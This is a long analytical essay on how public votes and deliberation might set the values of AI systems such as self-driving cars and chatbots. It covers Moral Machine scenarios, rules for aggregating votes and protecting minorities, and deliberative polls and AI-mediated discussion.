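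In the surveys, similar people also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked which outcome was more moral, which rule the law should impose, or which car they would buy. An organiser who wants to set a rule for everyone should probably ask about the rule, and should tell voters that it would apply to their own cars.

### What the scenarios leave out

Real decisions involve risks, whereas the people in most scenarios are certain to live or die. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of a car that can avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall. The passenger would be more likely to survive that crash than the rider would be to survive being hit. People who would accept one certain death to prevent five might not accept one to spare five people a 10% risk of death, or even a 30% risk. A vote on certain deaths doesn't show whether they would multiply the risk by the number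 of lives or refuse to kill anyone for the sake of a mere possibility.

The choice of features also influences the answers. Voters can weigh only the features the organisers show them, and listing a feature may suggest that it ought to count. This seems to have happened with the interviewee who changed their mind about working hours.

Most scenarios also leave out the cause of the danger. Awad and colleagues concede in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that in the standard crash, the car is driving at an unsafe speed near a crossing, its brakes fail, and the pedestrians stand still as if paralysed. Voters aren't told whether the owner skipped a brake inspection or the manufacturer ignored a fault. Many people would treat passengers differently if the passengers' own negligence had caused the danger. The kidney interviews give some support for this, because participants cared how patients had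 become ill. Some hesitated to count obesity against a patient if poverty or a genetic condition might have caused it. Without the cause, voters either ignore responsibility or guess at it, and those who guess differently are judging different situations.

Awad and colleagues defend the simple cases as controlled experiments that can reveal general principles. A realistic crash involves so many details that researchers could not tell which one had influenced the answer, and the result would apply only to very similar crashes. They left out the option of driving slowly and stopping in time because everyone would have chosen it. Some object that such crashes almost never happen. Awad and colleagues reply that a single one could badly damage public trust, and that ordinary driving involves the same trade-offs in the form of small risks.

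This is a good defence of using the scenarios to find out whether a feature matters to people, but it works less well for finding out how much the feature should count in a real system. If people apply thresholds, or care about dependents only when the dependents are young, a feature can affect their judgments differently in a bare scenario than in a more detailed one. Awad and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since they describe votes on scenarios where deaths are certain as a starting point for studying how to distribute risk, not as a solution.

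More realistic experiments can test whether a principle holds outside simple scenarios. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), people drove a virtual car and generally spared as many of the simulated people as they could. Other details had limited influence. This supports the idea that people prefer to save more lives, though no one was in real danger in the simulator either.

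Awad and colleagues doubt that behaviour in a driving simulator is the right standard. A driver has to react in an instant, but engineers program a car in advance, so it can do what people would want after thinking calmly. If that is the aim, quick votes on a website are also open to doubt, because people may not have thought about the question for much longer than a driver would.

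## How does the counting rule treat minorities?

Even if every vote is honest and well considered, someone has to decide how to count the votes. That choice affects how often people in a minority get their way.

### One person or one country

In a hypothetical vote, three countries decide whether cars should protect pedestrians or passengers when they can't protect both. The largest has 70 million people, and 60% of them favour pedestrians. The other two have 10 million each, and 60% in each favour passengers. Pedestrians win by 50 million to 40 million if each person gets one vote, but passengers win by 2 to 1 if each country gets one.

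Moral Machine data give a milder example. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* lists four countries' scores for sparing the young, on the project website's scale from 0 for the weakest national preference to 1 for the strongest. Mexico scores 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10. The average is 0.42 if the four countries count equally, but about 0.24 if they are weighted by population, because China has roughly 70% of the people. Even the lowest-scoring country favoured the young, so both averages represent a preference for sparing them. But a car programmed with the equal-country average would give age more weight against other features, such as the number of lives at risk.

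Grouping voters can also reverse a result within one country. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives the example of Al Gore in 2000 and Hillary Clinton in 2016, who received more votes than their opponents but lost the US presidency in the electoral college. Baum treats this as part of a wider problem. Anyone who wants a machine to follow society's views has to decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

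His example of standing is a self-driving car that can travel faster, which suits its occupants, or slower, which uses less energy and pollutes less. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, other people who breathe its exhaust have no say. In one study he cites, energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. Children are another hard case because elections usually exclude them, although about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Future generations and animals can't vote at all, but other people could vote on their behalf, as the pantry employees did for the people who ate 412 Food Rescue's donations.

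Values are difficult to measure because the same person can seem to hold different ones. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car trained on her driving would learn to speed, while a car trained on her answers about how people ought to drive would learn to save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and there is some reason to think each reveals her real view.

Designers can't leave these decisions to a vote, because someone has to decide who can vote before it is held. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that society has no single collective view for a machine to discover, and that a designer who defers to the public still makes ethical choices. This is a good reply to designers who hope a vote will spare them from thinking about ethics. It is a weaker objection to the view that people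 are entitled to a say, because someone who holds that view can argue that some ways of counting are fairer than others. Baum also accepts that designers who choose a machine's values without a vote face similar questions, such as whether future generations count.

The choice of who counts is also open to abuse. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people who want to bias a machine's values could even try to change who makes up society, for instance through fertility policy or genocide.

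### Majorities that go in a circle

Once the organisers have settled who votes, counting majorities may still fail to produce a winner. The standard example, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, needs only three voters and three alternatives:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

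Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is 2 to 1, so whichever alternative wins, there is another that two of the three voters prefer. If the organisers hold the votes in sequence, they can choose the winner by choosing the order. C wins if A faces B first and the winner faces C, but A wins if B faces C first and the winner faces A.

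Baum discusses a possible solution, which is to consider how strongly people feel. If voters 1 and 2 barely prefer B to C and voter 3 strongly prefers C, then C may be the best choice. But someone has to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade. One person may think that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever be told how to drive. Taken literally, both views are infinitely strong, so the designer has to treat at least one as weaker than its holder says.

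A majority cycle is awkward but not especially unfair to anyone, because a different voter loses each of the three votes above. Minorities have a more serious problem when the same people lose every time. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if the same 51% of voters agree on every decision, they win all of them under majority voting.

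### Averaging with a 30% minority

Averaging everyone's preference weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed, prevents cycles because each alternative gets a single score. It also gives a fixed minority some influence. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculated how much influence the minority has when the population consists of two groups and the members of each group agree with one another.

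Suppose that 70% of voters care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30% care only about whether it spares people who are obeying the law. The majority's weights on lives and legality are then (1, 0), and the minority's are (0, 1). Drawn as arrows on a graph, these weights are 90 degrees apart. Two groups always agree if their arrows point the same way and never agree if they point in opposite directions.

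Feffer and colleagues assume that the differences between two alternatives are equally likely to point in any direction on this graph. Under that assumption, the share of cases on which two groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees, so groups whose arrows are 90 degrees apart disagree half the time.

The averaged weights are:

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

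When the groups disagree, one alternative is better on lives and the other is better on legality. The minority wins only if its alternative's advantage on legality is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as large as the other's advantage on lives. To find out how often that happens, compare the angles. The averaged arrow is this far from the majority's:

arctan(0.3 / 0.7) = 23.2 degrees

The car therefore goes against the majority in 23.2 / 180, or 13%, of all cases. The minority gets its way in every one of these, since the averaged weights can't overrule both groups at once. The groups disagree in 50% of cases, so the minority's share of the disputes is:

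23.2 / 90 = 26%

The table repeats the calculation for groups that are further apart.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Angle between the average and the majority | Disputes the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

A 30% minority always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and its share shrinks as the two groups disagree more. When their weights point in opposite directions (180 degrees apart), the minority's weights cancel out part of the majority's without changing their direction, so the minority never wins.

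Feffer and colleagues see this as a fairness problem, but the minority would do worse under an ordinary majority vote on each case, where 70% outvote 30% every time. The share of disputes it wins also doesn't reflect how much each one matters. In the 90-degree example, the minority wins the disputes where the difference in legality is large compared with the difference in lives, which are probably the ones it most wants to win.

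This calculation also assumes that both groups' arrows have the same length. Noothigattu and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee equal lengths, because it gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently. If the minority's weights were twice as large, the average would be (0.7, 0.6), and the minority would win 45% of the disputes. A minority that voted erratically would win fewer than 26%. A minority's influence therefore depends partly on how consistently its members answer, which has little to do with fairness.

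### What happens when groups vote strategically

*Strategic voting* means reporting a preference one does not hold in order to pull the collective result towards the one that one does hold. Averaging rewards it. In the example with lives and legality, the majority could report weights of about (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted cars to favour people who cross illegally. The average weight on legality would then be:

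0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0

Only lives would count, and the majority would win every dispute. The minority could not counter this, because its honest weights already pull the average as far towards legality as 30% of the voters can. Neither group could do better by changing only its own report, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome of this kind. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that give the average exactly the direction it wants. If the average had any other direction, the majority would change its report, so the outcome would not be stable.

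They also proved that a stable outcome doesn't always exist. If the minority's share of the population is α (alpha), one exists only when the angle between the groups' true weights is less than:

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

The limit is 154.6 degrees for a 30% minority and 138.2 degrees for a 40% minority, so large minorities with sharply opposed views are the most likely to end up without a stable outcome. When the two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority gains by pulling the average away from the majority on either side. The majority can lean one way to cancel the pull, but the minority then does better by pulling the other way and the majority has to lean back, so whichever group reports last has the advantage.

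These results rest on several assumptions:

- The population has only two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights.
- Each group knows enough about the other to work out its best reply.
- People report their weights directly instead of voting on scenarios.
- The cases that arise are spread evenly in every direction.

Feffer and colleagues chose uniform groups to make the effect clear, and expect the problem to remain when people within a group differ. It probably does, but the numbers would change because group members who disagree partly cancel each other out when a computer averages their weights. A united minority facing a divided majority would therefore do better than in the table, and a divided minority would do worse.

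The second assumption matters more for the strategic result. A visitor to the Moral Machine did not know what other visitors wanted and answered 13 questions about random crashes, so it would have been difficult to work out which false preference to express. It would be easier in a vote that organisers repeat and publish, or one where campaigners tell supporters how to answer. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group needn't coordinate, as long as each knows the size of the groups and the direction of the average. But one person among a million hardly moves the average, and few people would bother to calculate the best lie. The result is most worrying for small votes by organised groups, such as pantries or hospitals, that know each other and have something to gain. Switching to a Borda count, which Lee and colleagues used for the food donations, would not necessarily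 remove the incentive to lie.

The groups in the Moral Machine data also seem to be closer together than 90 degrees. Nearly all countries favoured the same side of each trade-off, and so did the different groups of respondents. At 60 degrees, an honest 30% minority would win 28% of disputes. But however small the disagreement, a majority that could misreport perfectly would still win every dispute.

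### Medians, random voters and taking turns

Feffer and colleagues consider two kinds of rule that might resist strategic voting better. One uses medians. For each feature, the computer lines up all the voters' weights from lowest to highest and takes the middle one. A voter who exaggerates usually just moves further along a side of the line they were already on, which leaves the middle where it was. No individual can gain by misreporting, although a group acting together sometimes can. (Another kind of median, which finds the weights with the smallest total distance from everyone's, does not always protect against individual misreporting either.)

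Medians, however, are bad for fixed minorities. When 70% of voters share the same weights, the median weight on every feature is the majority's, so the minority loses every dispute even if everyone votes honestly. Averaging honest votes shuts the minority out completely only when the two groups want exact opposites.

The other rule picks one voter at random and uses that person's weights. Voters have no reason to lie, because the computer may follow exactly what they reported. If a minority makes up 30% of voters, there is a 30% chance that the voter picked is one of its members, so its influence matches its size. Of these rules, only this one is both proportional and immune to strategic voting.

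Economists have known about this method for decades and have mostly disliked it. Feffer and colleagues cite objections that it leaves too much to chance and that one person's preferences are a poor basis for important decisions. A randomly chosen voter might also hold views that almost everyone finds repellent.

The effect on the minority depends largely on how often the computer draws a new voter. If it draws once and programs every car with the result, the minority has a 30% chance of winning every dispute and a 70% chance of winning none. If it draws again for each crash, the minority wins about 30% of disputes, but two identical crashes can end differently, and no one could give the victims' families a reason. Some people would still consider that fairer than a rule under which the same group always loses.

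| Rule | Disputes won by a 30% minority, 90° from the majority | Resistance to strategic voting | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 26% if everyone is honest, none in a stable outcome with strategic voting | Weak | Rewards exaggeration |
| Median of each weight | None | Individuals can't gain by lying, but groups sometimes can | Ignores a fixed minority |
| Randomly chosen voter | 30% on average | Nobody gains by lying | Leaves serious decisions to chance |

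Chandak and colleagues study rules meant to give each group its share of a series of decisions without a lottery. If 20% of a university department works on one topic and always votes for candidates in that field, at least one in every five hires should be from that field. One of the rules they analyse makes each decision as it comes up, using no information about later ones.

Chandak and colleagues tested proportional voting rules on Moral Machine data by fitting a separate model to each country's answers and letting the models vote on new dilemmas. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country and let it decide alone. Unless the countries' preferences were already very similar, the voting rules' decisions satisfied the countries much more equally than the single model's did. They call this preliminary evidence that proportional rules could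 answer Feffer and colleagues' criticism.

Taking turns makes sense for hiring, where a group that loses this year can win next year. It is harder to defend for crashes, because the car's choice would depend on which groups of voters had got their way in earlier crashes. A pedestrian might die because the voters who would have spared her had already had their turn. The voters are also not the people in the road, so a fair division of decisions among voters doesn't ensure a fair division of risk.

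### Ruling options out

A minority may care more about avoiding a few outcomes it finds intolerable than about winning its share of decisions. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, therefore ask which options a society should rule out rather than which one should win. They call this *collective consent*. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The result is a list of permitted options, which can include every option or none, and someone else chooses from the list later.

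Dong and colleagues propose three reasons for ruling an option out, which they call blocking principles:

- *Sufficient support*: too few voters find the option acceptable.
- *Minority protection*: the option would come at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- *Decisively better options*: a clearly superior option is available. If everyone accepts some options, for instance, the permitted list should not include options that some people reject.

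The first principle needs only a threshold, such as approval by half of the voters. The second is harder to turn into a rule, because a count of approvals can't distinguish a united minority from scattered individuals who object for different reasons. Dong and colleagues adapt a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin, which gives each group the power to block a share of the options in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if none of its members finds the option acceptable and if:

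share of all options that every member prefers to this one > 1 − (members of the group / all voters)

Suppose ten voters are considering ten policies for self-driving cars. Seven voters accept policy P. The other three reject it, and all three prefer the same eight policies to P. Those eight make up 0.8 of the policies, which is greater than one minus the three voters' share of the electorate (1 − 3/10 = 0.7), so the three can block P however the other seven vote. If they had agreed on only seven better policies, they could not have blocked P, because 0.7 is not greater than 0.7.

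Larger groups need to agree on less to block a policy. Four voters could block P if they all preferred the same seven policies to it, while two voters would both have to rank it last. One voter couldn't block any policy in this example, even one that threatened their life. Protecting a single person requires something other than a count of votes, such as a right that no vote can override.

The rule gives minorities no protection when there are only two alternatives, as in most of the scenarios in earlier studies. Each alternative is then half of the options, so a group can block one only if it contains more than half of the voters. The veto becomes useful when people vote on a range of policies in advance, with enough options for a minority to find some it can accept. Voting on policies in advance also suits a method that may reject every option, since a committee can write a new policy but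 a car about to crash has to take one of the available actions.

A second weakness is that the veto rule can permit policies that hardly anyone accepts. If all ten voters reject a policy but disagree about what would be better, they may not form any group that can block it. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a version that compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who accept the policy:

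share of all options that every member prefers to this one > 1 − (members of the group / voters who accept this one)

With seven voters in favour of P, the three opponents now need to agree on six better policies instead of eight. If only four voters accepted P, three opponents would need to agree on only three better policies. When more than half of the voters reject a policy, they can block it without agreeing on anything better. Small groups still have power roughly in proportion to their size. To satisfy the third principle as well, Dong and colleagues add a final step that compares the remaining policies in pairs and removes the clearly inferior ones.

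The researchers tested these rules on Moral Machine data, with 137 countries as the voters. For each country, they fitted weights on 24 features to the answers of visitors from that country. They then generated 100 policies at random and used the weights to calculate how each country would rank them. In half of the 60 trials, each country accepted its top 20, 30 or 40 policies. In the other 30, it accepted any policy that matched its choice in more than half of the simulated dilemmas on which it had a strong opinion.

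All 60 trials contained at least one policy that every country accepted. No rule tested, not even a simple majority threshold, permitted a policy that a minority of countries could have blocked under the basic veto rule. But in every trial, the basic veto rule permitted at least one policy that fewer than half of the countries accepted, and typically only 28% supported the least popular policy it permitted. The recommended version of the rule never permitted a policy that fewer than half of the countries accepted.

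It is encouraging that 137 countries could agree on any policies, particularly in the trials where each accepted only 20 out of 100. But countries with such similar preferences are a weak test of minority protection. Simple majority approval did worse on other data. In 37 of 60 trials of a kidney allocation exercise with 301 individual voters, it permitted options that a minority could have blocked. In a set of votes on AI-written answers to ethical questions, it did so in 50 of 319.

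Dong and colleagues also assume voters are truthful and leave open how easily a group could gain by lying about what it finds acceptable. For example, a group might reject everything except its favourites to make full use of its veto.

Treating each country as one voter may also hide the minorities that most need protection. If 30% of the people in every country objected strongly to a policy, the fitted weights would mostly reflect the other 70%. All 137 countries could then accept the policy, in which case the veto rule would not protect the people who objected.

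## What does discussion add to a vote?

A veto lets voters reject an option, but someone else still chooses the options, and voters never have to explain their choice to the people it affects. The people who compared pairs of kidney patients, for example, couldn't hear from anyone on dialysis or suggest that one patient could wait for the next donor. People who organise deliberation try to supply the missing facts and reasons, and some also let participants change the options.

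### When talking improves a decision

Landemore and Page (2015) argue in *Deliberation and disagreement* that the right way to end a discussion depends on the task. In problem solving, a group needs to find a good option, which its members can often recognise as soon as somebody proposes it. Suppose a group is deciding which of two patients should get a kidney, and a nurse points out that one of them can safely wait a month for another. The group no longer has to decide who goes without. Landemore and Page still regard consensus as the ideal outcome for discussions of this kind.

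Prediction is different, because nobody can check the answer yet. Suppose three doctors guess that a transplant will add 6, 13 and 15 years to a patient's life, and the true figure turns out to be 12. Their average, 11.3, is closer than any single guess. This follows from a general fact about averages:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

In this case, the group's squared error is 0.4, which is the average individual squared error (15.3) minus the variance of the guesses (14.9). If the doctors talk until everyone defers to the senior one, who guessed 6, the variance falls to zero and the group is wrong by six years. Landemore and Page therefore suggest that people making predictions stop talking at "positive dissensus", while they still disagree, and combine their separate answers. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Landemore likewise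 treats majority rule as a tool for prediction and deliberation as a tool for solving problems.

A moral choice between two patients usually includes both tasks, since someone has to predict how long each patient would live, and someone may think of a way to treat both patients. The choice itself is not quite either task, because no later event will show that the older patient should have had the kidney. The argument therefore supports discussing the facts and the options before a vote, without pressing voters to agree. It also suggests that discussion is less useful once the scenario has two fixed outcomes, because voters who think of a better option can't choose it.

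Psychology also offers a case for discussion. Someone voting alone on moral dilemmas never has to answer an objection, and Mercier and Landemore propose in *Reasoning Is for Arguing* that individual reasoning works best when people use it to produce and evaluate arguments in public.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Its purpose, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), is to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. A typical online poll has five steps:

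1. A polling firm surveys a representative sample and invites some of the respondents to take part. Others form a control group, who answer the surveys but don't join the discussion.
2. Participants receive briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The organisers assign them at random to small groups, typically of 5 to 12 people according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), to discuss the proposals.
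4. Each group agrees on questions, and experts with opposing views answer them in front of everyone.
5. Participants and controls answer the survey again.

Participants answer individually, so the groups never have to reach consensus. Fishkin and colleagues have often found that average opinion changes substantially, and participants also know more afterwards. On some polarised issues, the two sides have moved closer together, though *DeliberationBench* limits this finding to complex policy questions that are not mainly about identity.

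A *citizens' assembly* uses many of the same methods as a deliberative poll but asks its members to write recommendations. Organisers usually invite randomly chosen households, then draw again among the people who accept so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Over several days or weekends, the members hear from experts and affected people, discuss the evidence, draft proposals, and vote on them. They can therefore drop an option the organisers had in mind or add their own. Participants in a deliberative poll can argue against a proposal, but they still rate the organisers' wording.

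### The 2023 forum on chatbots

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. Meta held it in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin leads, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to a weekend of video discussions and assigned 1,502 to a control group. 1,545 people took part in the discussions, and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

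Participants rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Chang and colleagues estimated the effect of the event by subtracting the change among the controls from the change among the participants, so that they didn't credit the discussion with shifts that would have happened without it. In Germany, for example, participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user fell by 0.69. Among the controls, who had no discussion, it fell by 0.50, so the estimated effect was −0.19, which could easily be due to chance.

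The table gives this adjusted change for six proposals. An asterisk marks a result that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the event had no effect.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user isn't informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
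| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | +0.32 | −0.43* | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| Allow assistants to give answers that some find offensive | −0.43 | +0.10 | −0.47 | +0.44 |
| Use online activity to personalise answers | −0.16 | −0.11 | +0.24 | −0.04 |

The clearest changes concerned privacy. Among American participants, opposition to using past conversations without informing the user rose from 36% to 52%. Support for using them when the user is informed and can delete them rose from 67% to 78% among Americans and from 75% to 88% in Spain.

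However, in every country, more than half of the final gap in support for these two proposals existed before the discussion. In Germany, 34% favoured the first and 78% the second before the event, compared with 25% and 81% afterwards. A well-worded ordinary survey would have revealed most of what the weekend revealed about attitudes to consent.

Other opinions hardly changed. Depending on the country, 68% to 78% of people wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship before the event, and 73% to 78% did afterwards. Chang and colleagues consider such results important too, because participants kept these opinions after hearing the arguments against them. That is reasonable, although the average can also stay steady when people change their minds in opposite directions.

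Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 adjusted changes were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the event probably changed some opinions, but several of the 30 may be flukes. The tests also treat participants as independent, even though people in the same group heard the same arguments, so some results are probably less certain than they look.

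Attendance is another weakness. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussion took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Those who gave up a weekend to attend may have been more interested in the subject or more willing to change their minds. In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, when chance would produce about two. The differences were mostly small, but they suggest that the two groups were no longer quite comparable. Chang and colleagues are therefore too confident in saying that their weighted results apply to each country's general population.

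Participants learned something about chatbots over the weekend, but most still did not understand the basics. The share who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces false information rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three countries and by 7 in Brazil. The share who could identify an accurate description of how chatbots work rose only from 30% to 37% among American participants, and it fell slightly in Brazil.

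### Who influences the discussion?

People who speak confidently can dominate a small group. To help prevent this, the Stanford software controls the queue, prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is rude. This can even out speaking time, but not education or fluency, so an articulate person may still persuade the others in the same two minutes that everyone gets. Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton write about language and power in "Inequality is Always in the Room", an essay in a collection on deliberative democracy from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

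The organisers have more influence than any speaker, since they choose the subject, the briefing material and the experts. An advisory committee checked the material for the 2023 forum, which reduces the risk of obvious bias. But Meta chose the countries, and the agenda was based on the assumption that companies would offer chatbots. Participants could ask for limits on humanlike or romantic chatbots, but the agenda included no proposal against releasing them at all.

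In each country, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was 4 to 9 percentage points higher after the event. More of them had also tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot by then, so their opinions may have been better informed. Still, a sponsor that sells AI products benefits from this result, which would be more convincing if an independent organiser found the same with different briefing material.

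It is also hard to tell which arguments persuaded people. *Beyond Polarization* could not match the transcripts from the 2023 forum and an earlier Meta forum cleanly to the survey questions, so it used those two events only to study overall changes in opinion.

### Later polls

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. The sample was 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. A second report titled *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025), lists 1,033 people in the control group.

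CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants again wanted control over their data, and preferred actively choosing what an agent remembered about them to having a default or being asked only once. After the discussion, fewer people agreed that AI would make people feel less lonely, whereas in 2023 agreement with almost the same statement had risen in all four countries. These results don't contradict each other, because the forums took place in different countries and a year apart, but they are a reason not to assume that discussion moves opinion in the same direction everywhere.

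A poll in October 2025 came closer to the usual subjects of scenario voting. It covered the regulation of algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, including in healthcare and housing. Stanford's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, who discussed proposals from Colorado's law on such systems. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law.

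Small samples limit what a poll can show. Even with perfect random sampling, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 202 people and about 14 with 52. Dropout makes this worse. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national poll on AI in which 1,068 people answered the first survey, 570 entered the discussion and control groups, and 271 completed the final survey.

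In November 2025, six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) joined a Stanford forum on AI agents with 503 people in India and the United States. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing material. According to Stanford's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they preferred this to having agents guess from language or location.

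Companies remain free to ignore these results. Broxmeyer wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that Meta was publishing the 2023 findings so that companies, researchers and governments could benefit. Meta also promises periodic updates on how each forum affects its decisions. These would let outsiders check whether the company listened, but they don't commit it to adopting what participants recommend. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from public input to public oversight.

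vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project with no company behind it, held a workshop on AI regulation in December 2024. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 30% of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and takes this low figure as a sign of entrenched views. The figure is hard to interpret on its own, because people in the kidney studies changed 6% to 20% of their answers when they simply saw the same question again.

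### Language models as mediators

Deliberation is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate parts of it. In *Science* in 2024, Tessler and colleagues described a system that drafts statements that people with different views might all accept. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each person in a group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model then drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. The group criticises the most promising statement, and the system revises it.

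The study had 5,734 participants, all in the UK. The main result, reported in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), is that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The statements also took account of dissenting views instead of just repeating the majority's, and participants' opinions often moved closer together afterwards. The machine's advantage is modest, but because it can serve many groups at once, it doesn't need to write much better than a person to be useful.

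The Habermas Machine provides less than full deliberation, because participants respond to the drafts without talking to each other and the system gives them no information about the subject. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. If everyone in a group shares a false belief about kidney transplants, a statement they all endorse may repeat it.

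Critics have also questioned whether discussion should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by the philosopher Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Landemore and Page's distinction leads to a similar worry. Agreement is a good sign when the group has found a solution, but if the group has only found wording vague enough for everyone to sign, its members still disagree and a designer has no rule to apply.

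The follow-up paper *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers this. It defines common ground as statements that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them. A statement can also record where the group agrees and disagrees, which would be more useful to someone deciding what to put to a vote.

A model can also help people reflect before they talk. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared AI-guided reflection with a static version and a control condition. Before the group discussion, 30.1% of people who reflected with the AI shifted their level of agreement, compared with 23.0% and 17.4% in the other conditions. By the end of the discussion, the overall change in opinion no longer differed between the three conditions. The AI-guided reflection seems to have led people to change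 their minds earlier without increasing the overall change. That is reassuring for anyone worried about AI steering people's opinions, but it also means that the extra step had little effect on the final result.

Other researchers want to reduce the work for participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and return to the discussion. It therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tested a similar idea by having people compare a direct discussion, a discussion between AI representatives, and a policy written by a single AI agent. The researchers sensibly asked participants whether their representative had said anything they would not say themselves. But the other members of the direct discussion were chatbots designed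 to behave like people, so the study can't show how representatives compare with a conversation between humans.

Replacing the participants entirely with language models has gone badly so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each language model tested, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate for three rounds. The simulated citizens matched neither the real panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Having them debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real results than having each one reason alone.

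Using AI to run discussions may also put people off. In a representative survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. Those who thought AI benefited society were more open to AI-run discussions. An AI-run forum could therefore over-represent AI enthusiasts, which would be a serious flaw if the subject were AI itself.

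### Proposals for a global assembly

In September 2026, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a global citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the race between companies and between countries to a stag hunt. All the hunters would rather catch the stag together, but any of them may settle for a hare if they don't trust the others to stay. Similarly, each country might prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because it expects its rivals to do the same.

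Landemore and Tang think the solution is assurance, which requires a way to verify what companies are doing and a witness that all sides trust. Evaluators hired by the companies can't reassure a rival government. An assembly that reflected the world's population and was independent of companies and governments might be more credible.

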